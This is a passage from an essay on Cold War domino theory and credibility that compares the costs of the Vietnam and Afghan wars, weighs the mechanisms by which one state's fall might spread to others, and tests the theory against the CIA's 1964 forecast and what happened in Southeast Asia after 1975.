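# Domino Theory and Credibility: Why the Superpowers Fought over Peripheral States

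## How small, distant states became worth fighting over

During the Cold War, their rivalry from about 1947 to 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other in open war, but they fought for, armed and funded governments across Asia, Africa and Latin America. Most of these states were poor and militarily weak. They were peripheral, meaning that they lay outside the main centres of industrial and military power and that none could shift the balance between the superpowers just by changing sides. Leaders in Washington and Moscow defended the expense largely by arguing that losing one of these states would have effects elsewhere. The best-known version of this argument is the domino theory, which held that if one state fell to communism, others would probably follow. A related argument concerned credibility, the degree to which others believe that a state will carry out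 its threats and promises.

The United States' costliest war in the periphery was Vietnam, and the Soviet Union's was Afghanistan. Each lasted about a decade.

### What the two wars cost

The US government's Vietnam War Commemoration counts about 23,000 American troops in Vietnam at the end of 1964 (*Week of April 9*) and a peak of about 543,400 in April 1969 (*Peak U.S. Troop Levels*), two months before President Richard Nixon ordered the first withdrawals. The National Archives' *Vietnam War U.S. Military Fatal Casualty Statistics* lists 58,220 American military deaths, 16,899 of them in 1968. About 9,500 died in 1970 or later, when the United States was already withdrawing troops.

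*Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (Daggett, 2010), a Congressional Research Service study, puts the cost of the Vietnam War to the United States at $111 billion in the prices of the time, or $738 billion in 2011 dollars. In 1968 the war took 2.3 percent of American economic output. These figures cover only spending beyond what the armed forces would have cost in peacetime. They leave out veterans' benefits, interest on war debt and aid to allies, so the full cost was higher.

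Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979 to shore up a communist regime that had taken power twenty months earlier. Their number rose from about 80,000 in 1980 to a peak of 124,000, according to Grau's study of the Soviet withdrawal, *Breaking Contact Without Leaving Chaos* (2007). The Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party admitted in its *CC CPSU Letter on Afghanistan* (1988) to 13,310 dead and 35,478 wounded by the start of May 1988. The final Soviet toll was about 14,500 dead.

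Soviet costs are harder to measure because Soviet prices were not market prices. The CIA's *The Costs of Soviet Involvement in Afghanistan* (1987) estimated spending of about 15 billion rubles through 1986, including 3 billion that the same forces would have cost in peacetime. To allow a comparison with Vietnam, the agency estimated that equipping and running the same force in the same way, at American prices and wages, would have cost the United States about $48 billion in 1984 prices, or $7 billion a year. The United States spent nearly $330 billion in Southeast Asia between 1964 and 1976, measured in the same prices, or about four times as much per year.

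The Soviet Central Committee put the cost of the war at 5 billion rubles a year, while the CIA's estimate was just under 3 billion for both 1985 and 1986. The CIA left out arms and economic aid to the Afghan government, but this aid came to only 400 to 600 million rubles a year, which explains a small part of the difference. Vladimir Toporkov, a KGB officer who advised the Afghan security services, later estimated that the whole decade cost the equivalent of $50 billion, including aid. *Lessons for Leaders* (Saradzhyan 2019), a review of Soviet and Russian writing on the war, reports his view that the sum was "neither catastrophic nor painful" for the Soviet economy. Toporkov thought the indirect costs, above all Western sanctions, did more harm.

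Far more Vietnamese and Afghans died than foreign soldiers. WorldAtlas' *How Many Americans Were Killed In The Vietnam War?* cites the Vietnamese government's 1995 estimate that about two million civilians and 1.1 million communist fighters died, along with an American military estimate of 200,000 to 250,000 South Vietnamese dead. For Afghanistan, the encyclopedia article *Soviet war in Afghanistan* puts civilian deaths at 850,000 to 1.5 million. None of these numbers is precise, and the gap between the low and high Afghan estimates is about forty-five times the Soviet army's own losses.

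Each superpower could afford its war financially, but neither could hope to recover the money from the country it was fighting over. The war in Afghanistan took only 2 to 2.5 percent of Soviet defence spending in the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union took about 90 percent of Afghanistan's natural gas, which, by the CIA's estimate, reduced the Afghan government's debt by more than $300 million a year. The gas went towards paying for arms and aid, which the CIA counted separately from the war. Even if it had been credited against the war instead, it would have covered only about 5 percent of the cost. South Vietnam had rubber plantations, rice land and harbours, but American importers could have bought rubber for a tiny fraction of the $111 billion the United States spent on the war.

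The CIA's analysts did not expect rising costs to change Soviet policy in Afghanistan, because they thought Soviet leaders would consider the political and security consequences of a withdrawal that looked like a defeat to be worse than the expense. If they were right, Moscow was spending much of that money to protect interests outside Afghanistan.

### Two blocs, nuclear weapons and new states

By the early 1950s most of the industrial world had taken a side. The United States led a bloc that included Western Europe, Canada and Japan. The Soviet Union controlled most of Eastern Europe and was allied with communist China until the two fell out around 1960. In Europe the two blocs' armies faced each other across a line that neither could cross without starting a general war. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, such a war risked becoming nuclear, and by the mid-1960s each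 side could have destroyed the other's cities even after absorbing a first strike. This made the line in Europe nearly impossible to move. A government that wanted to gain ground, or to stop its rival from gaining any, had to look for places where the other side would not risk nuclear war over the result.

As the European empires broke up, many of their colonies became independent states, and the membership of the United Nations rose from 51 in 1945 to 99 at the end of 1960. Many of the new governments were weak, some faced armed rebellions, and a good number declined to join either bloc. A state such as Laos might therefore change sides, which Belgium was not going to do.

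A superpower and such a government usually became patron and client. A patron is a great power that arms, funds or defends a weaker state, called its client. Clients could depend on their patrons almost completely. After the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, Moscow went on supplying the government in Kabul with everything from flour to ballistic missiles. Grau cites an estimate of three to four billion dollars of aid a year under the terms of the withdrawal agreement. With that help, the government survived a mutiny led by its defence minister and repelled a joint rebel assault on the city of Jalalabad. The aid largely stopped when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and rebel forces entered Kabul the following April.

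But clients also played an active part. Afghan leaders asked Moscow for troops about twenty times before it sent them, according to two Soviet generals whom Saradzhyan cites.

The main events in order:

- **1947:** President Harry Truman asks Congress for aid to Greece and Turkey and promises support to other governments that resist communist pressure.
- **1949:** Communists win the Chinese civil war. The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
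- **1950–53:** North Korea invades South Korea. American and Chinese armies join the war, which ends close to the line where it began.
- **1954:** Vietnamese communists defeat France, the colonial power in Indochina (Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia). A conference at Geneva divides Vietnam into a communist North and an anti-communist South.
- **1962:** The Cuban missile crisis brings the superpowers close to nuclear war.
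- **1965:** American combat units land in South Vietnam.
- **1973–75:** The last American combat troops leave. Two years later North Vietnam conquers the South, and communists take power in Cambodia and Laos.
- **1979:** Soviet troops enter Afghanistan.
- **1989:** Soviet troops leave Afghanistan. Communist governments fall across Eastern Europe.
- **1991:** The Soviet Union dissolves.

### Intrinsic and derived value

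A patron may want to keep a state for its intrinsic value, which lies in its own resources, location, industry or people, or for its derived value, which comes from the effects its loss would have elsewhere. A rough test is to imagine that the state changes sides and nothing else changes as a result, not even anyone's opinion. The value the patron would still lose is intrinsic, and the rest is derived.

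A state's intrinsic value can be hard to separate from the consequences its loss would have elsewhere, and this is more true of Afghanistan than of Vietnam. Afghanistan bordered the Soviet Union, and location counts as intrinsic value, so a Soviet leader who worried about American missiles on Afghan soil was thinking at least partly about Afghanistan itself. South Vietnam was across the Pacific from the United States, so an American case for defending it had to rely much more on consequences elsewhere.

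In *The President's News Conference* of April 1954, Eisenhower (1954) was asked what Indochina meant to the free world. He first described its intrinsic value, naming the region's tin, tungsten and rubber and then the people who might pass under a dictatorship. He then turned to its derived value, the "falling domino" principle, by which losing Indochina could lead to the loss of Burma, Thailand and Indonesia and threaten Japan, Australia and New Zealand.

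Derived value is itself a bundle of three different claims.

One explanation is that losses spread through neighbouring states. A new communist government can shelter and train guerrillas from the country next door and send them weapons across the border. This requires territory, supply routes and a weak neighbour, but it would work even if nobody outside the region were paying attention.

Another explanation is that losses spread through the beliefs of an audience, meaning the rivals, allies and domestic public that a patron is trying to influence. On this account, the audience watches what the patron does for one client and draws conclusions about the patron's resolve, its willingness to accept harm and risk over an issue. An ally may then look for protection from someone else, or a rival may challenge the patron elsewhere. The damage can occur on another continent, without any guerrillas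 crossing a border.

Another claim is that losing a client state matters simply because the rival gains it. This assumes that the contest is zero-sum, so whatever one superpower gains, the other loses in equal measure. On this view, the client's change of side is the whole of the damage, and it matters even if no neighbour follows and no ally is alarmed.

Politicians rarely separated fears about geography from fears about credibility. When an interviewer asked President John Kennedy in September 1963 whether he doubted the domino theory, Kennedy said he believed it and gave two reasons. The fall of South Vietnam would put the communists in a better position for a guerrilla attack on Malaya, and it would create the impression that the future in Southeast Asia belonged to China. The first danger depended on Malaya's location, but the impression could have formed as easily in Tokyo as in Kuala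 Lumpur. The Cold War International History Project notes that before the invasion of Afghanistan, Soviet leaders likewise feared an American foothold there and worried about their credibility with communist allies.

Treating the claims as one makes a policy sound better supported than it is, because they predict different things. Suppose Washington had let South Vietnam fall in 1965. If losses spread through neighbours, Laos, Cambodia and Thailand would have been in danger, but West Berlin would not. The danger would have shrunk with distance and with the strength of the governments in the way. Whether the Americans had fought first would have made little difference, and Washington could have given up Saigon and spent the war money on the Thai army and police instead.

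If losses spread through beliefs, West Berlin might have been in more danger than Thailand, provided that Soviet leaders took Vietnam as a sign of what the United States would do in Europe. Aid to the Thai police would have done little to reduce that danger. Washington's earlier promises would matter a great deal, because losing a state it had never promised to defend would not break a commitment. How it lost would also matter. Years of fighting might persuade other governments that the United States honours its commitments, or that its public is too tired to honour the next one.

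In a zero-sum view, the fall of Saigon is a loss that a gain elsewhere can offset, and it gives no reason to expect further losses. By that logic, the United States should have considered itself amply compensated for South Vietnam by events in Indonesia, where the army destroyed one of the world's largest communist parties in 1965 and 1966. The zero-sum view is weak because it assumes that the rival really benefits from what it gains. A new client state may need more money and arms than it can ever repay, as the Soviet Union found in Afghanistan.

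A single event can still fit more than one of these claims. If Thailand had turned communist after an American retreat, the cause could have been guerrillas crossing the Mekong or a loss of faith in Washington. An observer could have better distinguished the two causes by looking at states that bordered the fallen country but had no reason to doubt their patron, and at distant allies that had reason to doubt theirs but faced no guerrillas.

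## The domino theory and its test in Southeast Asia

### From Greece to Indochina

Seven years before Eisenhower compared falling states to dominoes, American officials were warning that the fall of Greece could lead to the fall of other states. In February 1947 the British ambassador in Washington explained in two notes that Britain could no longer afford to support the Greek and Turkish governments. Greece would need $250 million for the rest of the year, according to the Marshall Foundation's *The Truman Doctrine* (2014), and Turkey a smaller sum. The British expected that without this help both countries would lose their independence and the whole Middle East would come under Russian control.

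Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official in the State Department, made a similar argument in a memorandum of 21 February, *Crisis and Imminent Possibility of Collapse in Greece* (1947). He warned that a Greek surrender to Soviet domination "might eventually" cost the West the Near and Middle East and northern Africa. It would also strengthen communist minorities in many other countries. He was less careful when the administration had to win over the leaders of Congress. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold Warriors*, Secretary of State George Marshall spoke first and failed to move the legislators. Acheson then asked to speak and compared Greece to a rotten apple in a barrel. He said the rot would spread to Iran and everything east of it, to Africa through Asia Minor and Egypt, and to Europe through Italy and France.

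The historian Edwin Moïse points out in *The Domino Theory* that the geography was odd. Greece's only non-communist neighbour was Turkey, which already bordered the Soviet Union, so a communist Greece would not have exposed any new country to a communist neighbour. Communism could have spread from Greece to Italy and France only by encouraging the large communist parties there.

In November 1948 Madame Chiang Kai-shek, the wife of China's president, told Americans that if China fell, all of Asia would follow. Few senior officials in Washington accepted this, and China fell the next year. The French president, Vincent Auriol, said something similar about Indochina in January 1949, when he refused to negotiate with the Vietnamese communist leader Ho Chi Minh. Moïse thinks the Americans came to the idea mostly on their own. Japan had overrun nearly all of Southeast Asia within months in 1941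 and 1942. According to Espena's (2019) review of *Arc of Containment*, Wen-Qing Ngoei's history of the region, Ngoei argues that American planners learned from this to see the region's states as bound together. But Japan had used a large navy and army, and no communist power in Asia had forces like these that could reach Indonesia.

By April 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, were writing that the fall of Indochina would "undoubtedly" bring down the rest of mainland Southeast Asia. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, went further in March 1953, saying that the loss of any one of Japan, Indochina, India, Pakistan, Iran or the NATO alliance would set off a chain reaction in which the United States would lose all the others. Butterly argues in *Rhetoric and Reality* that when Eisenhower spoke to reporters on 7 April 1954, he was making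 public a view that had been forming since the end of the Second World War.

Eisenhower's prediction was more ambiguous than the domino image suggests. He spoke of the "certainty" that the last domino would go over very quickly, and then of only a "possible sequence of events", so his critics and defenders can disagree about how strong a claim he made. Five weeks later, after the French had lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu, he no longer spoke as if one domino's fall must bring down the rest. The aim now was to build up the dominoes "so that they can stand the fall of one", as quoted in the Wilson Center's *World War II, Race, and the Southeast Asian Origins of the Domino Theory*.

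### How one loss could cause another

American officials had at least five different ideas about how one country's fall to communism would cause others to fall, and they often used several in the same speech.

In the most literal version of the domino theory, a newly communist state would serve as a base from which an army could invade the next. Moïse traces this fear to the Munich conference of 1938, at which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Less than two years later, he had overrun Poland, France and most of the countries between France and Norway. Americans of Eisenhower's generation could picture Chinese armies doing the same through Laos and Thailand. But China had bordered Laos, Burma and Vietnam long before 1954, and when the communists took over North Vietnam, the Chinese army did not move down to the new frontier.

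Support for insurgents in neighboring countries was a more realistic danger. Kennedy used this argument about Laos in April 1963, in the news conference reproduced as *President Kennedy's View of the "Domino Theory"* (1963). Laos had only two million people, he said, but it lay along the Mekong, and its loss would increase the danger to northern Thailand and put pressure on Cambodia. The argument finds some support in Moïse's observation that, of all the countries under communist rule during the Vietnam War, only the Soviet Union and Cuba had become communist without bordering on communist territory. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Soviet army had installed most of the governments in Eastern Europe, which is different from helping guerrillas. The count also leaves out countries that bordered communist states for decades and did not turn communist, such as Finland, Turkey,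 Iran and India.

A revolution can also encourage others by succeeding. The countries need not share a border, as long as the other country has a movement strong enough to imitate the revolution. This is the best interpretation of Acheson's worry about Italy and France. The Chinese government likewise presented the war in South Vietnam as proof that local rebels could beat an American client without setting off a world war.

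Eisenhower added an economic argument about Japan. He argued that Japan had to trade to live, and that if it lost Southeast Asia as a trading area, it would have to turn to the communist countries. Japan was an industrial power, so the stakes were far higher than in Laos. But the argument only works if most of the region has already fallen for some other reason. Losing trade with Vietnam alone would have hardly affected Japan. The danger depended on its losing trade with Indonesia, Malaya and Thailand as well.

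The last idea was bandwagoning, or siding with the power that seems to be winning, as opposed to balancing, or siding against it. Nixon, then out of office, argued in January 1965 that if Southeast Asians decided communism was the wave of the future, they would "go Communist before the wave engulfs them". He thought Thailand especially likely to do this, because it had kept its independence by being on the winning side. Bandwagoning needs neither an army nor guerrillas, so it could turn a whole region communist quickly. Moïse concludes that American predictions rested mainly on such perceptions of which side was winning. Officials seldom tried to show that Vietnam's people or resources would make the communists strong enough to take the next country.

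Would-be conquerors have believed in bandwagoning too. The political scientist Randall Schweller, in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), quotes Napoleon's view that his power would fail without new victories. But Stephen Walt, in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), studied the alliances that Middle Eastern states made between 1955 and 1979 and found that threatened states balanced far more often than they bandwagoned. He argued that they did so because joining a dangerous power means trusting it not to turn on them later. A state that joins the other side stays protected and has more say, because its new partners need it more. If Walt is right, a communist victory in Vietnam should have pushed Thailand towards whoever was willing to oppose Hanoi.

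Walt allowed for exceptions. Weak states next to a strong one are more likely to give in, and so are states that cannot find an ally. Several of the supposed dominoes were weak and close to China. Whether they had an ally depended largely on what Washington did next, so the same defeat in Vietnam could have led them to give in or to resist. Schweller objected that Walt had looked mainly at states under threat, while ambitious states often join the winner for a share of the gains. That might describe Indonesia in 1964, when President Sukarno was trying to break up Malaysia, but not Thailand or the Philippines, which had little to gain from a communist advance.

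### What the odds imply

How much all this should have worried a patron depends on probabilities that officials almost never gave. Suppose a state worth 1 to its patron stands in front of five others worth 10 each. In a chain, each of the five can fall only after the one before it, and does so with probability p. The nearest neighbour then falls with probability p, the next with probability p², because two links have to give way, and the fifth with probability p⁵. The expected further loss, meaning the average over many repetitions, is

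10(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵).

Suppose instead that the loss of the small state affects all five directly, and each falls with probability p regardless of what happens to the others. The expected further loss is then 50p.

| Probability p | Expected loss in a chain | Expected loss from one shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36.9 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 9.7 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 5 |

In a chain where p is 0.9, a patron could sensibly spend more than thirty times the small state's intrinsic value to save it. Where p is 0.1, the derived value is about equal to the intrinsic value, and the case for a large war disappears. Most of the argument over Vietnam was about which row of this table Southeast Asia belonged in, though the participants used words like "undoubtedly" instead of numbers.

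Eisenhower's "certainty" about the last domino was a very strong claim. Even if each of five successive steps, from one state's fall to the next, has a 90 percent chance of happening, the last state has only a 59 percent chance of falling. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the last state's chance is 3 percent. For the last state to have a 90 percent chance of falling, each step needs a probability of about 98 percent.

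A chain and a shock also call for different policies. In the middle row, where p is 0.5, suppose the patron can spend enough on the nearest neighbour to cut its chance of falling to 0.1. In a chain, this also protects every state behind that neighbour, and the expected loss drops from 9.7 to 1.9. After a shock, it protects only the neighbour, and the expected loss drops from 25 to 21. A patron who believes in chains can therefore give up the first state and defend the next one, while a patron who believes in shocks has to reassure every state at once or prevent the shock.

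### The CIA's forecast of June 1964

In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson, who did not want a large war in Vietnam, asked his officials whether the domino theory was true. The CIA's Board of National Estimates, a panel of senior analysts under Sherman Kent, answered on 9 June in the memorandum *Would the Loss of South Vietnam and Laos Precipitate a "Domino Effect"?* (1964). Six days later William Bundy, the State Department's senior official for the Far East, had the memorandum added to the papers for a meeting in the secretary of state's conference room.

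The board criticized a fair version of the theory, in which one country's fall would weaken the resistance of others and make their fall easier, even if it did not directly cause it. It assumed a clear defeat, in which American forces had left Indochina and communists governed both South Vietnam and Laos. A slower defeat, by way of a neutral government, would probably have similar but milder effects.

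Kent and his colleagues expected a "simultaneous, direct effect" on every country in the Far East, rather than a wave passing from one country to the next. They thought only Cambodia might fall quickly. Communism might spread further, but they did not think this was inevitable, and it would take time, during which events could turn against the communists.

The board still expected the loss to be "profoundly damaging" to the American position in the Far East, mainly because the United States had promised so often and so publicly to prevent it. Other governments would doubt both its will and its ability to contain communism elsewhere in the region. America's enemies would be encouraged, and other states would lean further towards accommodation with the communists. How far would depend a good deal on what Washington did after the defeat. In terms of the five-state example, the board was predicting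 a shock that would make most countries shift their policies somewhat but topple very few of them.

Kent's board had a military reason for its relative calm. American power in the region rested on the chain of islands from the Philippines to Japan, and Eisenhower had feared that losing Indochina would leave this chain outflanked. The board thought that as long as the United States could use its island bases, it could probably still deter China and North Vietnam from open attack. The board also considered protecting islands from subversion a different problem from protecting mainland countries.

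The Joint Chiefs disagreed. When Bundy asked them whether the United States could hold a line further back, they replied that there was none in Southeast Asia. They said Thailand would fall "almost automatically", and Burma probably would too. The government therefore had two competing official forecasts before the first American combat units landed, and the events of 1975 offer some way of judging between them.

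### What happened after 1975

The board made a forecast for nearly every country in the region. The table's right-hand column shows the outcome after the communist victories in spring 1975.

| Country | The CIA board's forecast, 1964 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | Its ruler, Prince Sihanouk, would seek an accommodation with the communists sooner; a quick fall was possible | Communists took the capital two weeks before Saigon fell |
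| Thailand | Almost certain to move towards neutrality and cooperate less with Washington | Had American forces leave by 1976 and sought terms with Hanoi, then sided with China against Vietnam in the 1980s |
| Burma | Little change, since it had already nearly cut its ties with the United States | Stayed neutral and isolated |
| Malaysia | Would want a clear American promise of defence against Indonesia | Sought better relations with Hanoi; Indonesia was by then a partner |
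| Indonesia | Would try harder to crush Malaysia | Had been under anti-communist military rule since the mid-1960s |
| Philippines | Nationalists would demand limits on American bases, without changing government policy | Distanced itself from Washington in public; the bases stayed until the early 1990s |
| Taiwan | Disheartened, but unlikely to make a deal with the communists | Made no deal; Washington itself ended formal relations in 1979 |
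| Japan | More neutralist feeling and some new limits on bases, but no major change | Raised questions about American guarantees and kept the alliance |
| China | More confidence and prestige, which would encourage revolutionaries elsewhere | Fought a war against communist Vietnam in 1979 |

The board's predictions were much more accurate than the Joint Chiefs'. Neither Thailand nor Burma fell. For the first year or two, Thailand did almost exactly what Kent's analysts had predicted. Then Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978 and put its army on the Thai border, and Thailand joined China in opposing Vietnam. Hardly anyone in Washington in 1964 would have guessed that the ally would be China, but Walt would expect a threatened state to behave this way once it can find a strong ally.

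The board's largest errors, on Indonesia and China, arose because it was imagining a defeat in about 1964. By the time the defeat came, the Indonesian army had destroyed the country's communist party and pushed Sukarno aside, and China had fallen out with the Soviet Union and begun talking to Washington. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Evolution and Interpretations* stresses how far the communist states had split by 1979, when China invaded Vietnam, a Soviet ally, for attacking China's ally in Cambodia. Advocates of the domino theory had usually been vague about which communists would take over the next country, which mattered because some of them turned out to be more willing to fight each other than to attack Thailand.

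The domino theory seemed more plausible to people writing soon after the defeats. The Intercollegiate Studies Institute's *An Imperial Recessional*, an essay from this period in a conservative American journal, accepts that the region was not going to fall like a row of dominoes. But it gives real evidence of a serious American loss. Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore were seeking terms with Hanoi, and the members of SEATO, the American-led alliance for Southeast Asia, were dissolving it. The essay concludes that the United States was no longer the region's preferred partner.

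Ngoei (2019), in *Arc of Containment*, takes a longer view and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The anti-communist governments chose to strengthen their ties with Washington after Saigon fell, and American policymakers spoke of a "reverse domino effect". The two accounts can be reconciled, because a government whose patron has just lost a war next door has good reason both to be polite to the winner and to ask the patron for more help. Observers in 1975 could see the politeness, but the help took longer to become visible.

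The economist Bryan Caplan gives the theory its most generous assessment. In *The Domino Theory Reconsidered*, he suggests that a quantitatively minded believer would have predicted in 1954 that three to five more countries would turn communist within five to ten years. South Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia did, although it took two decades, and Caplan calls this result far from a crushing defeat for the theory.

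The communist victories in South Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos are weak evidence for the domino theory, because all three countries were parts of Indochina, which Eisenhower had named as the first domino. He expected Burma, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula and Indonesia to follow, and none of them did. Nor did the three countries fall one after another as the domino image implies. Their fall is better described as one long war that Vietnamese communists and their allies won in three places. Cambodia fell before South Vietnam. Laos fell afterwards, but Moïse explains that Hanoi could have won there much earlier and held back to avoid complicating the struggle for the South.

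### Whether the war bought time

Defenders of the war respond with a good argument that 1975 was the wrong year to test the theory. Walt Rostow, Johnson's former national security adviser, said in 1969 that Asia "would fall" if the United States pulled out of Vietnam. When it pulled out and Asia did not fall, Rostow argued that the war had given the rest of the region the time it needed. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister from 1959 to 1990, said the same in his memoirs. In 1965 Thailand, Malaysia and the Philippines all faced armed communists, Indonesia had one of the largest communist parties in the world, and Singapore had just become independent. Ten years later most of these countries were richer and better governed, and China was less interested in revolution abroad. On this view, a communist victory in Vietnam could have brought down the region's other governments in 1965, but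 the American intervention delayed it until they were strong enough to survive it.

We can't know what would have happened in the region if American troops had not fought in Vietnam in 1965, so the argument depends on specific links between the war and events elsewhere. The most important is the link to Indonesia, by far the largest country in the region. Some defenders claim that the American stand in Vietnam gave Indonesia's generals the confidence to move against the communists in October 1965. Moïse judges the evidence for this very weak. The generals also had a more immediate motive, since rebels within the army had just murdered six of their colleagues and the survivors blamed the communist party.

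Ngoei's history weakens the argument that the Vietnam War bought time for the region, because much of the effort that contained communism there came before 1965 and from people other than the Americans. As Espena summarises the book, local nationalists who already distrusted China and the Chinese minorities in their own countries worked with Britain, and later with the United States, to defeat the left. The British fought the communist insurgency in Malaya, which had failed by 1960. The creation of Malaysia in 1963 and the Singapore government's suppression of its socialist opponents strengthened the line of anti-communist states, and Sukarno's loss of power in Indonesia completed it. In this account, Vietnam was the exception in a region that was moving towards the United States anyway.

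Espena criticizes Ngoei for saying too little about the Philippines, but her example supports his argument. With American help, the Philippine government broke a communist rebellion so thoroughly that its leader, Luis Taruc, surrendered in 1954, eleven years before American combat units went to Vietnam.

Beijing's view was similar. Premier Zhou Enlai told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that Southeast Asia had more institutions for containing China than anywhere else in the world, according to a History News Network essay. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand had by then formed ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. After Saigon fell, a senior Singapore diplomat reminded the Americans that ASEAN had always been "on your side", according to Ngoei's chapter *The Vietnam War and the Regional Context*.

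None of this refutes Rostow and Lee outright. Lee was running one of the countries in question, and his judgment of how exposed it felt in 1965 deserves weight. But the timing suggests that if anyone gained time for Southeast Asia, British soldiers in Malaya and policemen in Manila and Singapore had already gained much of it, with far less loss of life and money.

Both sides of this debate tend to skip the question of whether the fall of these states would have mattered. The political scientist Jerome Slater raised it about Central America in his 1987 article *Dominos in Central America: Will They Fall? Does It Matter?*, and it applies just as well to Asia. Slater thought American policymakers exaggerated what they stood to lose in the Third World. In the five-state example, the value of 10 for each neighbour is as much an assumption as p is. If each is really worth 2, the expected loss in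 a chain with p at 0.9 falls from 36.9 to 7.4. Defenders of the bought-time argument therefore need to show both that Thailand or Malaysia would have fallen and that their fall would have hurt the United States more than the war did.

### Measuring how far political change spreads

One region in one decade is a small sample for judging how often political change spreads between neighbours. In *The Democratic Domino Theory* (2009), the economists Peter Leeson and Andrea Dean estimated how often changes in democracy spread this way, using Polity scores for more than 130 countries between 1850 and 2000. These scores rate each country every year from −10 for total autocracy to +10 for total democracy.

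Their main model treats a country's change in score over a four-year period as partly a response to its neighbours' changes over the same period:

ΔD = α + ρWΔD + βD₀ + γX + ε

Here ΔD is the change in a country's score, D₀ is its score just before the period began, X stands for other influences, α is a constant and ε is the unexplained remainder. WΔD is the average change among the countries that border it. For the United States, Canada and Mexico each count for half. The main coefficient, ρ, is the share of the neighbours' average change that a country "catches". If ρ were 1, a country would match its neighbours' average change point for point, and if it were 0, they would have no effect on it. Leeson and Dean also ran a second model, which looks for spillovers in the part of each change that the other variables cannot explain.

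They found that ρ was positive but small, at about 0.11. It fell to about 0.05 or less in most versions of the model that also controlled for permanent differences between countries and for worldwide events in a given year. A few versions gave higher estimates. The highest, about 0.33, covered the years since 1951 and excluded islands, and it fell to between 0.12 and 0.18 with the same controls. A follow-up article, *Comparing the Spread of Capitalism and Democracy*, applied the method to economic systems and found a similarly modest rate of spread.

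To show how little this is, Leeson and Dean imagined American democracy collapsing from a score of 10 to 3, the level of Iran in the late 1990s. Canada, whose only neighbour is the United States, would lose about 0.8 of a point, and Mexico, which has three neighbours, about 0.3. By the same arithmetic, if Laos and Cambodia had each dropped by ten points, Thailand, which borders four countries, would have dropped by roughly half a point. Because each country passes on only about a tenth of what it receives, almost nothing would have reached Malaysia through Thailand. This result is much closer to the bottom row of the five-state table than to the top.

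The study cannot settle the Cold War argument, as Leeson and Dean make clear, because it measures democracy, not communism or loyalty to a superpower. South Vietnam under its generals was not a democracy, and its fall to the communists mattered much more to Washington than any change in its Polity score. The study also includes only countries that existed for the whole of a sample period, so Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Malaysia appear only in the sample that begins in 1991. Some of the spread it finds may not be influence, since neighbours often change together because they suffer the same slump or the same foreign pressure. That would make the true domino effect even smaller.

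An average over a century and a half can also hide a rare cascade, and one did occur at the end of the Cold War. When it became clear in 1989 that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev would not send troops to save the communist governments of Eastern Europe, they fell one after another within months. Moïse thinks this closely resembled the cascade the domino theory had predicted, and Caplan considers it a better example of a domino effect than anything in Southeast Asia. However, a shared shock explains it better than a chain reaction from one country to the next. All these governments depended on the Soviet army and lost its protection at the same time. Hungary's example certainly encouraged East Germans, but East Germany's rulers would have been in trouble without it. South Vietnam's neighbours had no such common weakness, because none of them relied on Saigon, and most had armies and police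 forces that could fight insurgents without American troops.

### Why the theory is hard to test

In *System Effects* (1997), the political scientist Robert Jervis described a deeper problem with tests of this kind, which he called the domino theory paradox. Leaders who believe that one loss will bring on others will work hard to prevent them by sending money and weapons to the next country in line, signing treaties with it and making threats on its behalf. If they succeed, no more dominoes fall, and the theory looks false because leaders acted on it. Caplan makes the same point when he calls the theory's predictions self-reversing.

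After both of the large communist victories in Indochina, the United States acted to protect the region's remaining non-communist states. Dulles said in May 1954 that the domino theory had assumed the threatened states would face the danger alone, and that it need not apply if they joined an alliance. SEATO was formed within months. After 1975, Ngoei finds, Washington renewed its economic, political and military commitments to its remaining allies in the region. The neighbouring states were also frightened and took their own precautions. The fact that Thailand had not fallen to communism by 1980 could therefore mean either that it had never been in danger or that these measures had helped protect it.

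Taken too far, the paradox would mean that no evidence could count against the theory. But it applies only where somebody acted, so the theory can be tested where a state fell and nobody did much to protect its neighbour. Burma after 1949 comes close. Moïse lists the reasons to expect it to follow China: a long and almost undefended border, part of it disputed; roads that could carry military supplies; and anti-communist raids into China from Burmese soil, which gave Beijing an excuse to intervene. Burma also had a communist rebellion. Top officials in Washington had not accepted that China's fall would bring down its neighbours, and they made no large effort to defend Burma. Its government survived anyway, next to a communist state far larger than any in Indochina.

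Northern Vietnam, which also borders China, did fall. The communists there already had a strong army and wide support when China began sending them weapons and training in 1950, and they beat the French within four years.

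## Reputation for resolve as a reason to fight

A government may fight for a client state even if it expects no neighbouring state to fall next, because rivals and allies are watching. American officials described what was at stake with these observers as resolve, credibility, reputation or prestige, and often used the words interchangeably. A crisis over a small Chinese island shows how the terms differ.

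Quemoy is an island a few miles off the Chinese mainland. When the communists won the civil war in 1949, the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, moved his government to Taiwan, and his troops held on to Quemoy. The communists shelled the island in 1954 and again in 1958. The United States had promised to defend Taiwan, and Eisenhower had to decide whether to risk a war over Quemoy too.

American resolve was how much risk and loss Eisenhower would actually have accepted over Quemoy. The credibility of his threats was how far Mao Zedong's government believed them, so a successful bluff would have had credibility without resolve. The American reputation for resolve was what Mao or the Soviet leaders would infer from Quemoy about how the United States would act in the next crisis, perhaps over Berlin. Because a reputation exists only in the minds of observers, Soviet leaders might have seen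 weakness in a retreat that British leaders thought sensible.

Prestige is recognised standing among states. Leaving Quemoy under fire could have lowered the prestige of the United States by making it look humbled, even if nobody changed their forecast of what it would do over Berlin. Governments may want prestige for its own sake, but losing it would not by itself have made Berlin less safe. Losing a reputation for resolve might have put Berlin at greater risk, which is why such a reputation can give a patron a reason to fight for a worthless place.

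### Schelling's argument

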